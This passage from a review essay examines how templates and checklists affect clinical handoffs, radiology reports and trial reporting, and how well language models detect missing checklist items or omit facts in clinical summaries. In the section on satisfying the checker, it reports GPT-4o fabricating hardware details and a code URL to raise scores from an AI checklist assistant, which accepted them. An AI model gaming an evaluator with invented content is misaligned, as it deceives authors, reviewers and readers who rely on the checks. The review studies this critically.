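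The template had space for the missing information, since a blood clot plainly belongs in a patient summary, but the doctors did not write it down. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether more specific headings would have helped, or whether the notes were worse before the hospital introduced the tool. It also counted everything in the assessment and plan of the daily progress note as required, whether or not a night doctor would have needed it, so the share of notes that were dangerous may be far below 65%.

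Errors became more common the longer a patient stayed, appearing in 47% of notes on the first day and 86% from the sixth day onwards. By then, 87% of the omissions about assessment or diagnosis had already been in an earlier note, so doctors were apparently leaving the old text in place. Most of the false statements about plans had also been true when first written. A checker who only looks for empty boxes will miss this outdated text.

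### Structured and free-text radiology reports

Radiology is a good field for comparing templates with free text, because several people can report on the same image. In a free-text report, the radiologist describes the findings in their own words. In a structured report, they fill in a template, sometimes by choosing from menus.

Structured reports usually score much higher for completeness than free-text reports. In *Structured reporting of head and neck ultrasound examinations* (2019), nine examiners wrote both kinds of report for 43 patients. The structured reports were 94.4% complete and the free-text reports 45.6%, although a structured report took almost three minutes to write, over a minute longer than free text. *The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck sonographies* (2026) found that structured reports were 72.4% complete and free-text reports 20.5%,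 based on ten cases. In *Structured reporting of dental panoramic images in a hospital-based radiology setting* (2026), evaluators judged that 3% of structured reports and 96% of free-text reports omitted key features. However, a dentist wrote all the structured reports and radiologists wrote the others, so the study compared two professions as well as two formats.

The design of the comparisons partly explains these gaps in completeness. Nobel, van Geel and Robben (2021), in *Structured reporting in radiology*, reviewed 63 papers, most of which reported some benefit. They point out that researchers often had experts agree on which findings a report should contain, then built those findings into the template, and sometimes had the same experts score the results. Radiologists writing free text could therefore be marked down for omitting findings that only the template listed. Such a study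 measures the combined effect of agreeing on what belongs in a report and putting it into fields.

According to Nobel and colleagues, only one study in their review was randomised. In that study, published as two papers in 2009 and 2010, Johnson and colleagues compared free text with a point-and-click system for reporting brain scans of patients with a possible stroke. The system did not make reports more accurate, more complete or clearer. Nobel and colleagues think the result may be specific to that system and that kind of scan. This is reasonable, but the result would also be expected if most of the benefit elsewhere came from agreeing on the list of items to report.

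An experiment with chest X-rays had a similar result. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, told readers which five kinds of finding to report, whether they were writing free text or using a template. Agreement with an expert panel was almost the same, with a kappa of 0.58 for free text and 0.60 for the template. Readers took 88 seconds per X-ray with free text and 37 with the template. With only eight readers, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in accuracy.

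### Do readers overlook what the template leaves out?

The comparisons of completeness are good evidence that people report more of the listed findings when they have a list in front of them, but they contain little about findings that were not on the list. *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology* (Bink, Benner and colleagues, 2018) looked at both, using brain scans of 60 patients with newly diagnosed tumours. Two other neuroradiologists had already written free-text reports on each scan, and Bink reported on it again using a 21-item template.

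Of the free-text reports, 30% did not say whether the tumour involved areas needed for functions such as movement or speech, and 20% gave no measurement of its size. Brain volume, a required item only because the template listed it, was missing from 85%. This omission is less worrying than it looks, because a tumour that presses on the brain can make brain volume impossible to judge, and a radiologist may sensibly concentrate on the tumour.

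The template had no item for the tumour's texture, so the free-text reports showed more clearly whether the tumour contained dead tissue, cysts or solid areas. Bink and colleagues planned to add this item. They probably would not have noticed the omission if they had scored both kinds of report only against the template.

The structured reports also missed three findings that the free-text reports included: a second, very small tumour on a nerve near the ear, a bulge in an artery, and a small area of dead tissue from a blocked vessel. The template had relevant items for all three, covering the number of tumours, blood vessels and the kind of scan that shows blocked vessels. Bink and colleagues suspect that readers who have completed the list feel they are finished and do not search hard enough for anything else. But Bink worked alone and without the patients' clinical details, whereas two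 people were responsible for each free-text report. Having a second person could easily account for three extra findings in 60 patients.

Khoobi and colleagues recorded where six trainee radiologists and two medical students looked as they read. The template covered an enlarged heart, congestion, fluid around the lungs, cloudy areas and partial collapse of a lung. When readers used it, their gaze clustered on the middle and lower parts of the lungs, where these findings appear. They tended to look less at the tips of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs. A broken collarbone or a small tumour at the tip of a lung would be in one of these areas.

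This is the most direct evidence of displacement in these studies, but it is far from conclusive. The researchers judged where readers looked from coloured maps, each with its own colour scale, so the amount of attention cannot be compared between maps. Everyone wrote free text in the first session and used the template on the same X-rays at least two weeks later, when they may already have learned where to look. The researchers scored accuracy only for the listed findings, so they could not tell whether anybody overlooked a tumour or a broken bone.

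Other studies give no sign of displacement, though they are not well suited to finding it:

- Gormly, Brown and Agarwal (2024), in *Errors in oncology CT*, examined 134 reports on cancer scans with known errors, nearly all of them overlooked findings. Radiologists had used a template for 92 of the reports, and the researchers found no significant link between templates and errors. All 134 came from a database of discrepancies, however, and without knowing how many error-free reports used a template, one cannot work out whether templates made errors more likely.
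- *Accuracy of Outsourced Radiology Reports in Emergency Surgical Care* compared 43 structured and 149 free-text reports on abdominal scans. The structured ones more often covered most parts of the abdomen, including incidental findings, and the odds that they mentioned bones and soft tissues were nine times as high. The hospital's own radiologists wrote 77% of the structured reports but only 54% of the others, which may explain some of this.
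- Nobel and colleagues list a study of neck scans in which a checklist reduced missed findings other than fractures, while the number of missed fractures did not change. Here the list seems to have drawn attention beyond the injury that everyone was looking for.

A proper test would use images with known abnormalities that the template does not cover. Researchers would randomly assign readers to report in free text or with the template, then count how many of these abnormalities each group reported. The template would be displacing these findings if the template group reported fewer of them, but not if both groups reported equally few.

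### When a filled item misleads

A filled-in item can also be a problem. *Structured reporting* (Francis, 2019) describes radiology templates with ready-made phrases such as "no gallstones", which stay in the report unless the radiologist deletes them. These phrases can then appear in the report of a patient who no longer has a gallbladder. A checker would mark the gallbladder as reported, and the statement is true, but a patient who reads it will reasonably wonder whether anyone looked at the images.

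In trial reports, a well-completed checklist item can hide a more serious problem. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. It compared the planned outcomes in protocols and trial registries with the published articles. All five journals were listed as endorsers of CONSORT, whose 2010 checklist, then in force, required authors to report any changes to their planned outcomes.

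There were undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the trials (87%). Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes. Of the 818 planned secondary outcomes, only 55% appeared anywhere in the articles, and 367 were missing. Authors also added 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Two of the journals said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, but the articles included almost exactly as many undeclared new outcomes as the planned secondary outcomes they left out.

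One of the trials tested a treatment for hepatitis C. The investigators had planned to report whether the virus was still undetectable four weeks after the end of treatment. The article instead gave a result for the fourth week of treatment. The two results can differ because a drug may suppress a virus that returns as soon as the patient stops taking it. Someone who checks the article alone finds an outcome with a definition and a time point, and has no reason to mark anything as missing. The journal's editors confused the two time points when they defended the article.

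Choosing outcomes after seeing the results makes it much easier to find an apparent benefit. The trials had an average of 12 planned secondary outcomes. If a drug does nothing, and each of 12 independent outcomes has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Readers need to know about all 12 to discount a result that looks significant by chance.

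Some editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* disagreed with the project, arguing that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be poor ones and that registry entries are often vague or out of date. Goldacre and colleagues reply, correctly, that CONSORT allows authors to change outcomes as long as they disclose it. But the editors have a point about how to read the 87%. The team deliberately did not judge whether a discrepancy affected a trial's conclusions, so the figure includes trivial discrepancies and is not the share of trials with misleading results.

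The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. One of these, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, said that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. It also suggested that readers could compare articles with protocols themselves. That comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial, most of it spent on what amounts to two lines of the checklist.

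### Why a completed checklist is not a quality score

CONSORT and PRISMA warn against adding up the items in a report and treating the total as a grade for the research. The total shows only how much the authors disclosed.

Suppose one trial's report covers 40 of CONSORT's 42 lines and states that the staff enrolling patients could see which treatment came next. Another trial's report covers only 34 lines but describes a central telephone service that kept the order of treatments secret. The second trial's result is more trustworthy, even though its report covers fewer lines.

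A simple total also gives every checklist item the same weight, so the word "randomised" in the title counts as much as a description of how the investigators concealed the allocation. Authors who want a higher total can start with whatever is easiest to add. Authors in the PLOS ONE trial mainly added details of how the animals were kept, which raise the total but give readers almost no information about bias.

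Ambe and colleagues raise a related objection to grading handoffs. After a patient comes to harm, an investigator with a template can easily find a missing item and call it the cause, even if the real problem was an overloaded department or an argument about which team was responsible. A template also lets people who have never done the job audit it. They can see that a heading is blank, but not that the receiver already knew the answer. Ambe and colleagues would rather have experienced clinicians assess handoffs, though they do not explain how to get them to agree. Expert judgement would have problems too, since the doctors who classified errors in the nine-hospital study of I-PASS often disagreed.

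### A fixed minimum with room for more

Defenders of templates can reply that a fixed minimum frees attention for the unusual, since a doctor who does not have to remember to mention allergies should have more thought to spare for whatever is odd about the patient. The chest X-ray experiment partly supports this, because the template saved 51 seconds per image and readers reported less mental effort. But they did not spend the saved time searching the rest of the image. The less experienced readers looked at the X-ray for an average of 16.5 seconds with the template and 28.4 seconds when writing free text. The more experienced readers looked for 6 seconds with the template and 8 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

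These readers had little reason to look for other findings, because the experimental template had no place to record them and the instructions concerned only the five listed kinds. The version the hospital uses for patients has free-text sections for abnormalities such as broken bones or air around a lung, so its radiologists may behave differently in their daily work. The experiment shows that a template can save time, but it doesn't show that people will use this time to look for something unexpected.

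The other reply is that a template can include an open field, as many do. *Structured reporting of x-rays for atraumatic shoulder pain* describes a template that lets radiologists type an entry when no predefined option fits. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Structured Reporting Web Tool* describes one for bulges in the main abdominal artery, with a free-text area intended especially for additional findings. In its usability test, four readers reported on 16 scans and were faster with the template. This result doesn't show whether readers used the free-text area for findings they would otherwise have left out. To test that, researchers would have to compare the same template with and without the field.

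An open field gives doctors a place to write information that the other items don't cover, but it does not help if they never noticed the finding or did not think it worth typing. The handoff notes that Arsoniadis and colleagues studied were almost entirely open fields, and most still lacked something. Bink and colleagues suggest a separate step instead, in which the radiologist completes the template and then checks the images again for findings that no item covered. They did not test this, but it addresses the feeling of being finished once the template is complete, which an open field may not.

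Whether the field is optional could matter too. If it is, a blank is as ambiguous as an omission in a trial report, because the radiologist may have found nothing else or may not have looked. A form can require the radiologist to write "no other findings", but those words are so quick to type that they are weak evidence of a search, and they are no evidence if the form inserts them automatically.

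## Can a language model tell that a required item is missing?

The specialist who checked manuscripts at BMJ Open spent about 11 minutes on each CONSORT item, and few journals can pay for that. A language model can go through a paper and a whole checklist in less than five minutes for under a dollar, so researchers have tested whether it does the job well enough. They give the model a document and a template, have it label each item as reported, not reported or not applicable, and compare its labels with those of human experts.

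Showing that an item is missing is harder than showing that it is present. A model can show that a trial report describes allocation concealment by finding one sentence about sealed envelopes. To show that the description is missing, it has to search the whole report, judge that no passage is good enough, and determine that the item applies. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that models checking notes of medical consultations without a template were much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions. They suggest this is because an omission leaves no text to check. A template should make omissions easier to detect because it lists what to look for.

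### Sixteen models and 150 trial reports

The CONSORT benchmark by He and colleagues appeared in November 2025. Two methodologists independently judged each of 150 trial reports on the 37 lines of the 2010 checklist, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. Of the 5,550 labels, 15% were "non-compliant" (missing or inadequately reported) and another 15% were "not applicable". Sixteen models then received the same reports and the checklist, without worked examples.

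| Kappa with the experts | Models |
|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.28 | DeepSeek-R1, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5mini, GPT-5, gpt-oss-20b |
| 0.10 to 0.17 | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32b, Mistral-Small-3.1, Qwen3-235B, GPT-4o |
| −0.02 to 0.02 | Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick |

The models were good at recognising reported items, with F1 scores of up to 0.89. For missing items, GPT-5mini had the highest F1 score, 0.385, and most models scored below 0.35. A model with a score of 0.385 finds less than a third of the missing items if half of its flags are right. A program that flagged all 5,550 items as missing would score about 0.26. GPT-4o scored lower than that, at 0.166, because it failed to flag most of the missing items.

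These figures are approximate. The study's best overall F1 score (0.634) is higher than the average of its best scores for the three labels (0.617), so the researchers must have averaged the results in a way they do not explain.

Some of the poor performance may come from how He and colleagues set up the task. They told the models to list only the items that were missing or not applicable, and counted every other item as reported, including any that a model had overlooked. The models also received no figures or tables, where authors usually put the flow of participants and the characteristics of each group. This could lead models to flag those items as missing when they had been reported, but it doesn't explain why models failed to flag items that were missing.

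### The two most common mistakes

The models' written reasons show that their most common error was treating "not reported" as "not applicable". For example, a model would write that the article did not mention any changes to the trial's methods, so the item on changes did not apply. The experts had labelled such items non-compliant.

He and colleagues attribute this mistake to a lack of understanding of what a guideline requires. That seems too harsh, because the models' instructions did not include the researchers' rule on silence, which goes beyond CONSORT's own wording. The instructions' only example of "not applicable" was the items on blinding in a trial without blinding. A person with the same instructions might well have given the same answer, and it would be easy to test whether adding one sentence to the instructions solves the problem.

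The other, less excusable mistake was that models often cited a description of how the investigators generated the random sequence as proof that they had concealed it. The checklist treats these as separate items because a random list can still be visible to every doctor. The experts found that 62% of the reports did not adequately describe concealment, so a checker that makes this mistake fails on one of the items where authors most need a reminder.

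### Better results on manuscripts submitted to The BMJ

Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and Di Girolamo got much better results in *Pragmatic Assessment of Different AI Large Language Models*, which used 50 trial manuscripts as submitted to The BMJ. In February 2025 they uploaded each PDF to three chatbots and asked for a table with all 37 CONSORT items and the passage that reported each one. One of the researchers, an expert in trial methods, had done the same by hand.

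| Model | Items it answered | Missing items it flagged | Present items it wrongly flagged | Accuracy on answered items | Right answers as a share of all 1,850 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 96% | 61% | 34% | 65% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88% | 98% | 7% | 93% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 56% | 0.6% | 93% | 74% |

The abstract gives sensitivity and specificity but doesn't define which answer counts as positive. Its figures are consistent only if about 15% of the answers were positive, so "positive" presumably means that an item is missing. If so, Gemini's F1 score for missing items was about 0.8, twice the best score in the larger benchmark.

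Gemini and Claude had almost the same accuracy, although Gemini found nearly all of the missing items and Claude found only a little over half. These figures exclude items a model did not answer, and Claude left a fifth of its table blank. If the models tended to skip the difficult items, their results look better than they should.

It is not clear why the models did so much better here than in He and colleagues' study. Asking for a row and a passage for every item may have helped, because an item the model skipped could not then pass as reported. Providing the complete PDFs may also have helped. But one person produced the answer key, and the abstract leaves open whether a vague statement counted as reported. If it did, the task was easier, since many of the gaps in He and colleagues' data are items that authors mentioned but did not report adequately.

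High scores can also come from guessing the usual answer. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Assessing the Adherence of Randomized Controlled Trial*, Jiang, Ying and colleagues turned CONSORT and SPIRIT into 119 questions, such as whether a paper gives the dose of a drug, how often patients took it and for how long. GPT-4o's average F1 score was 0.856, but a program that always gave the most common answer to each question, without reading the paper, scored 0.764.

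*SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM*, a benchmark, takes the same approach, dividing checklist items into smaller elements and having a model answer from retrieved passages. The system agreed with the human labels (0.796) about as well as two annotators agreed with each other (0.782), as measured by AC1, which corrects for chance differently from kappa. Its F1 score of 0.822 is for finding evidence that an element was reported, so it does not directly show how often the system detects a missing one.

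Results for trial abstracts are similar. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (Laï-king and Paroubek, 2025) reports 85% accuracy on the CONSORT list for abstracts with the best combination of model and prompt. The researchers first had to correct the answer key for one dataset. The original assessors had looked for the source of funding in the whole article, but the models saw only the abstract, so the researchers relabelled funding as missing. A checker's results can differ from the answer key without either being wrong if the two are based on different texts.

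### Checking systematic reviews against PRISMA

*Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (Kataoka, So and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar benchmark, which used systematic reviews that human assessors had already labelled. The models could answer only yes or no for each item, so they could not confuse "not reported" with "not applicable".

The researchers first tested whether models need to see the checklist. Ten models judged ten emergency medicine reviews, with and without the text of PRISMA in the prompt. They were right 45% of the time without it and about 79% of the time with it, and the format of the list made no difference. The models had probably encountered PRISMA in training, but they still did badly when they had to recall what an item such as 13c requires. It therefore helps to paste in the list when asking a chatbot whether a paper "follows PRISMA".

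With the checklist, accuracy ranged from 71% for GPT-4o to 83% for Grok-4-fast. Small differences between models mean little, because the samples were small and even a single model's results varied. In a preliminary test on five reviews, Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy varied from 76% to 83% depending on how much text it could use for reasoning, and more reasoning did not consistently help.

The models differed much more in the kinds of mistakes they made. A typical review in the benchmark reports 28 of 41 items in the main text, which leaves 13 gaps. Qwen3-Max recognised 95.1% of reported items and detected 49.3% of missing ones. For GPT-5, the figures were 77.2% and 85.7%. Applied to the typical review, these rates give the following results, rounded to whole items:

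| Model | Gaps found | Gaps missed | False alarms | Right answers out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 6 | 7 | 1 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 11 | 2 | 6 | 33 |

Both models are right about 33 items, or 80%, but an editor would see different errors from each. Qwen3-Max flags seven items as missing, nearly all of them correctly, but misses more than half of the gaps. GPT-5 finds almost every gap, but about a third of its 17 flags are wrong. The comparison is rough because Qwen3-Max's rates come from 120 rehabilitation reviews and GPT-5's from the ten emergency medicine reviews, so part of the difference may be due to the reviews.

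GPT-5's mistakes would be less harmful for most journals, because an author can answer a false alarm by pointing to the right page, whereas an omission the checker misses will probably remain in the published paper. But authors who get six unnecessary requests may stop taking the other 11 seriously.

In Kataoka and colleagues' study, GPT-4o detected only 34% of the missing items in the emergency medicine reviews and 32% in ten rehabilitation reviews. They nevertheless recommend GPT-4o and the Qwen3 models for initial screening, "to minimize missed items". But they treat "reported" as the positive answer, so these models' high sensitivity means that they rarely flag a reported item as missing. An editor who wants to find gaps would be better served by a model with high specificity.

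### Items that models almost never flag

Whether a model detects a missing item also depends on which item it is. Across the 120 rehabilitation reviews, there were 14 items that Qwen3-Max never flagged as missing, although each was missing from at least one review.

| PRISMA item | Reviews in which it was missing | Gaps Qwen3-Max flagged |
|---|---|---|
| How the authors tabulated or displayed results (13c) | 92 | 0 |
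| Other variables they collected (10b) | 75 | 0 |
| Outcomes for which they sought data (10a) | 68 | 0 |
| How they combined results, and why that way (13d) | 38 | 0 |
| How they assessed the certainty of the evidence (15) | 76 | 73 |
| Source of funding, in the abstract | 113 | 112 |

The first four items account for nearly a quarter of the gaps the model missed. A likely reason is that nearly every review contains something related to them. A review will have tables and mention outcomes even if the authors never define the outcomes or explain how they made the tables, and the model apparently marks the items as reported on that basis. A missing assessment of certainty of evidence is easier to detect because authors who assess it normally use the word "certainty" or name the GRADE system. If neither appears, the item is almost certainly missing.

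False alarms were concentrated in a few items too. Qwen3-Max wrongly flagged the item on amendments to the protocol in 50 of the 58 reviews that reported it, and the item on availability of data and code in 55 of 91. A journal could give such items to a person and leave the item on certainty of evidence to the model. It would have to test each new model item by item, though, since another model may fail on different items.

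### Disagreement among models and among experts

Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, had three models assess the same 20 immunology trials. ChatGPT-4o rated them 81% compliant on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 55%. A journal that required 90% compliance would have accepted five of the papers if it used ChatGPT-4o and none if it used either of the other models.

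The models differed most on the item that asks why the trial ended or was stopped. Authors often don't mention this if their trial ended as planned, so the score a model gives depends on how it treats the omission. The three models agreed almost completely on whether a paper gave its background and objectives, which nearly every paper does. Tsybulnik and colleagues had no human labels, so their study cannot show which model was right. They also gave no credit for items that did not apply, which makes the papers look less complete than they are.

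ChatGPT-4o's high scores are consistent with its results on the PRISMA benchmark, where it tended to approve items and wrongly flagged only 3% of the reported ones. In the BMJ manuscripts, however, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 34%. A model's tendency to approve or flag items can therefore change with the instructions or the documents, so a journal would need to test the exact set-up it plans to use.

Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how well any model can score. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) tested six versions of GPT and Claude 3 on CONSORT-AI, an extension for trials of AI systems. The best model, a GPT-4 version, matched 86.5% of an earlier review's labels for the 11 items that CONSORT-AI adds, across 41 trials. When the researchers labelled the trials themselves, the same model matched 81.6% of their labels.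 The two sets of human labels agreed with a kappa of 0.65, so a model that matched one set perfectly would still be marked wrong on some items under the other.

The models did worst on the CONSORT-AI item about which input data were eligible, averaging 48.8%. A trial of software that reads X-rays may have rules about which patients can take part and separate rules about which images are good enough, and a report that gives only the first has not covered this item. This resembles the confusion between generating and concealing a random sequence, because the report gives the right kind of information about the wrong thing. The study does not report how often the models detected missing items. What it calls recall is actually precision, because the formula divides by the number of items the model marked as reported.

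Agreement between models is not good evidence that they are right. *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on rheumatology papers, using STROBE, a checklist for observational studies. On the item about how authors handled patients who dropped out, the two models agreed moderately with each other, but Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the senior reviewer less often than expected by chance (AC1 of −0.252). An editor who trusted the two models whenever they agreed could have accepted a mistake that both had made.

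The checklists may be part of the problem. *Ten simple rules for developing a reporting appraisal tool* argues that people should not use reporting guidelines to judge other authors' manuscripts, because the guidelines are comprehensive lists of what to write, while assessors need questions that different people will answer in the same way. If this is right, a model's low kappa on an item such as "sufficient details to allow replication" is partly due to the item's wording, and splitting items into narrower questions should help both people and models.

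It is hard to tell how much newer models have improved. In the PRISMA benchmark's second round, on ten rehabilitation reviews, Gemini 3 Pro was right 81% of the time and GPT-5.1 80%, compared with 83% for the older and much cheaper Grok-4 Fast. With so few reviews, these differences could be due to chance. AI companies have since released stronger models, which the studies comparing models with experts did not include. The low detection rates are therefore for models from 2024 to early 2026 and may be out of date for the best current ones. Disagreement among experts will remain a problem no matter how much models improve.

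### Deciding first what is required

A checker could avoid confusing "not reported" with "not applicable" by first asking whether an item applies and then, if it does, whether it is present. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) tried this with SBAR handoffs in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*. Hospitals rarely share handoff notes because the notes contain private patient information, so the researchers had a language model write 5,000 artificial ones with known gaps. They trained several systems on some of the notes and tested them on others.

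| System | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Qwen, with instructions but no training on the notes | 0.408 |
| Simple statistical model based on word counts | 0.711 |
| BioClinicalBERT, a small medical language model trained on the notes | 0.745 |
| Two-step system that first decides which items are required | 0.791 |

The improvement from 0.745 to 0.791 is modest but makes sense, because a checker that first establishes that a patient takes no medicines will not count a missing medication plan as a gap. The same method could be tried with CONSORT, for example by checking whether the trial was blinded before looking for a description of the blinding.

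The test is weak evidence of how well these systems would work on real handoffs. A program that only counts words scored 0.711, so the artificial notes probably contain giveaway phrases wherever something is missing. Real notes written by tired nurses would not reliably contain such phrases. The comparison with Qwen is also uneven, because the other systems were trained on thousands of similar notes and Qwen was not. Even in this favourable setting, BioClinicalBERT missed about a quarter of the gaps that the researchers classed as relevant to safety.

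### When authors use the checker themselves

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, requires authors to submit a 15-question checklist with their papers. They answer yes, no or not applicable to questions such as whether the paper reports error bars, and justify each answer. In 2024, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered authors an assistant based on GPT-4 that compared these answers with the paper and suggested improvements (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*). Only the submitting authors saw the results.

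This checker had the opposite fault from most of the models in the CONSORT benchmark, because it flagged problems with nearly everything. It marked all 234 submissions "needs improvement" on at least eight of the 15 questions, and more than half of them on 12 or more. The researchers had suspected that the model would be too strict and had told it to use its lowest score sparingly. They had no expert labels, so nobody knows how many of these verdicts were justified.

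Among the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. Many authors said the assistant had asked for something that was already in the paper. One author had discussed the "interpretability" of a model, and the assistant wrongly inferred that the research involved human subjects. Still, of the 63 authors who completed surveys both before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful. Only about a third of the submissions led to a survey response, and people who volunteer to test an AI assistant may be easier to please than others.

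Some false alarms arise because the checker does not see the whole document. The NeurIPS assistant read only the first 15,000 words of very long papers and could not read figures. Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues (2026), in *CheckSupport*, describe a tool that runs a small model, Llama 3.1, on an ordinary computer so that manuscripts stay private. It fills in checklist items with 88% accuracy, but it reads the paper in short stretches and sometimes misses information that lies outside them. (The 88% may be too low, since the researchers counted some correct reports of missing information as errors.)

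### Satisfying the checker without improving the paper

Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could get better scores without changing their papers. They had another model, GPT-4o, revise each of the authors' justifications up to three times using the assistant's feedback and keep the best-scoring version. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

Some of the new justifications were false. GPT-4o described computer hardware that the paper did not mention and made up a web address for the code. The assistant gave these answers full marks, although it had the paper and could have checked the hardware description against it. It seems to have judged the justifications more on how complete they sounded than on whether the paper supported them.

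Honest authors also worked on their justifications more than on their papers. When asked what they would change, 14 said they would add detail or page references to their checklist answers, and six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing. Authors submitted 40 papers a second time, and over half of the justifications they had revised at least doubled in length. Longer justifications may help a conference organiser find things, but they give readers of the paper no new information.

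A stricter design would ignore what authors say about their paper and accept an item only if the model can quote the sentence that reports it. An ordinary program could then confirm that the quotation appears in the text, which would have exposed the invented hardware. The quotations would also make the model's approvals easier to check, since an editor could see within seconds that a quoted sentence about the random sequence doesn't mention concealment.

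Authors could still get past such a checker by putting a false sentence in the paper. A model that sees only the article cannot disprove a claim such as "An independent pharmacist kept the allocation list." Few authors may be willing to lie like this, but a checker that demands an answer to every item makes it more tempting. Researchers quoted in *What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully?* worry that strict wording may "force people to lie/mislead" about steps they never took. They would prefer items that let authors admit they skipped a step, for instance by stating that no public protocol exists. A model could accept such a statement as a complete answer, which would give authors less reason to make something up.

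## Do AI-written handoffs and summaries omit less when they follow a template?

Hospitals now use language models to write some documents, including summaries of emergency visits, consultation notes and handoffs to the next team. These texts often omit something important. Published omission rates range from about 3% to 96%, but much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

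### How often AI-written summaries leave something out

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise 100 randomly chosen visits to an emergency department in San Francisco. It condensed each doctor's note, typically about 800 words long, to about 235 words. Two junior doctors compared the summaries with the notes and found that 47 of the 100 omitted something relevant, most often a finding from the physical examination, such as a heart murmur. A senior doctor rated most of the omissions as fairly harmless, but thought two could lead to permanent harm. One summary did not mention that staff had declared a stroke emergency, and another left out the measured pressure in the patient's eye. The older GPT-3.5 wrote longer summaries of about 370 words and still omitted something in 50 of them.

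Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, asked ten physicians to try a summarising tool built into their hospital's record system. In their comments on 147 summaries, the physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and false information five times. Nobody checked the summaries against the records, so a physician could report a missing fact only if they already knew it or looked for it. Some of the gaps also came from the tool, which used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only a few thousand words at a time. One physician found that it had summarised just two notes.

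The lowest omission rate comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. In 18 experiments, they mostly had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of 25 primary care consultations. Doctors checked the transcripts sentence by sentence and marked 1,712 of 49,590 (3.45%) as wrongly left out. They classed 286 of these omissions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

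The highest omission rate comes from a newer model, Gemini-2.5-pro. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had it summarise 25 hospital stays, and two clinicians independently confirmed at least one important omission in 24 of the summaries. The clinicians were reviewing suggestions from tools that search for omissions, so they probably found more than they would have unaided.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result | Who decided what mattered |
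|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Summaries with at least one omission | 47% | Two junior doctors |
| Kahl and colleagues | Comments about missing information | 46 on 147 summaries | The physicians trying the tool |
| Asgari and colleagues | Transcript sentences wrongly left out | 3.45% | Two doctors, with a senior one settling disagreements |
| Lin and colleagues | Summaries with an omission that both clinicians confirmed | 96% | Two clinicians, reviewing suggestions |

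### Why the rates differ so much

An omission rate per sentence looks small because a consultation contains many sentences, such as greetings, that nobody would put in a note. Asgari and colleagues found 1,712 omissions, or 3.8 per note. If these had been spread randomly across the notes, about 98% of notes would have had at least one. There were 0.64 major omissions per note, and the same calculation gives 47% of notes with at least one major omission, which happens to match the San Francisco figure. The true share was probably lower because the major omissions clustered in a few experiments.

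Asgari and colleagues also report that 1.47% of sentences in the notes contained hallucinations, which are statements the source does not support. There were 1,712 omissions and 191 hallucinations, a ratio of nine to one. The omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage because it is a share of transcript sentences, and the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes. The researchers consider hallucinations more dangerous because 44% of them were major, compared with 17% of omissions. A given hallucination was therefore more likely to be major than a given omission, but there were more major omissions overall (286, compared with 84 major hallucinations).

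The researchers also defined omissions differently. Lin and colleagues separated salience, or how much a piece of information deserves a place in the summary, from coverage, or whether the summary includes it in any wording. Other studies tend to merge the two. Williams and colleagues had reviewers check ten parts of each visit, such as allergies and scan results, but let them decide what was relevant within each part. Fox and colleagues used a stricter standard for their test notes. They counted missing facts that the conversation had established, though they acknowledged that a concise note can properly leave some out.

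Few of these studies used a fixed list of what a summary must include, as CONSORT does for trial reports, so another group of doctors might have found quite different omission rates. Kahl and colleagues suspect that this affected their results, because emergency and primary care physicians want different things from a summary and the tool gave both the same kind. Hallucination rates vary just as much. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites figures from 1.47% to 61.6% and proposes a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation.

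People also leave things out of notes. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of four omissions per human-written note, about the same as in their own experiments. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI summary above the human one in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it did not omit important information. An omission rate of 47% is therefore a reason to check AI summaries, but it does not show that a doctor would have done better.

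### Handoffs written to a template

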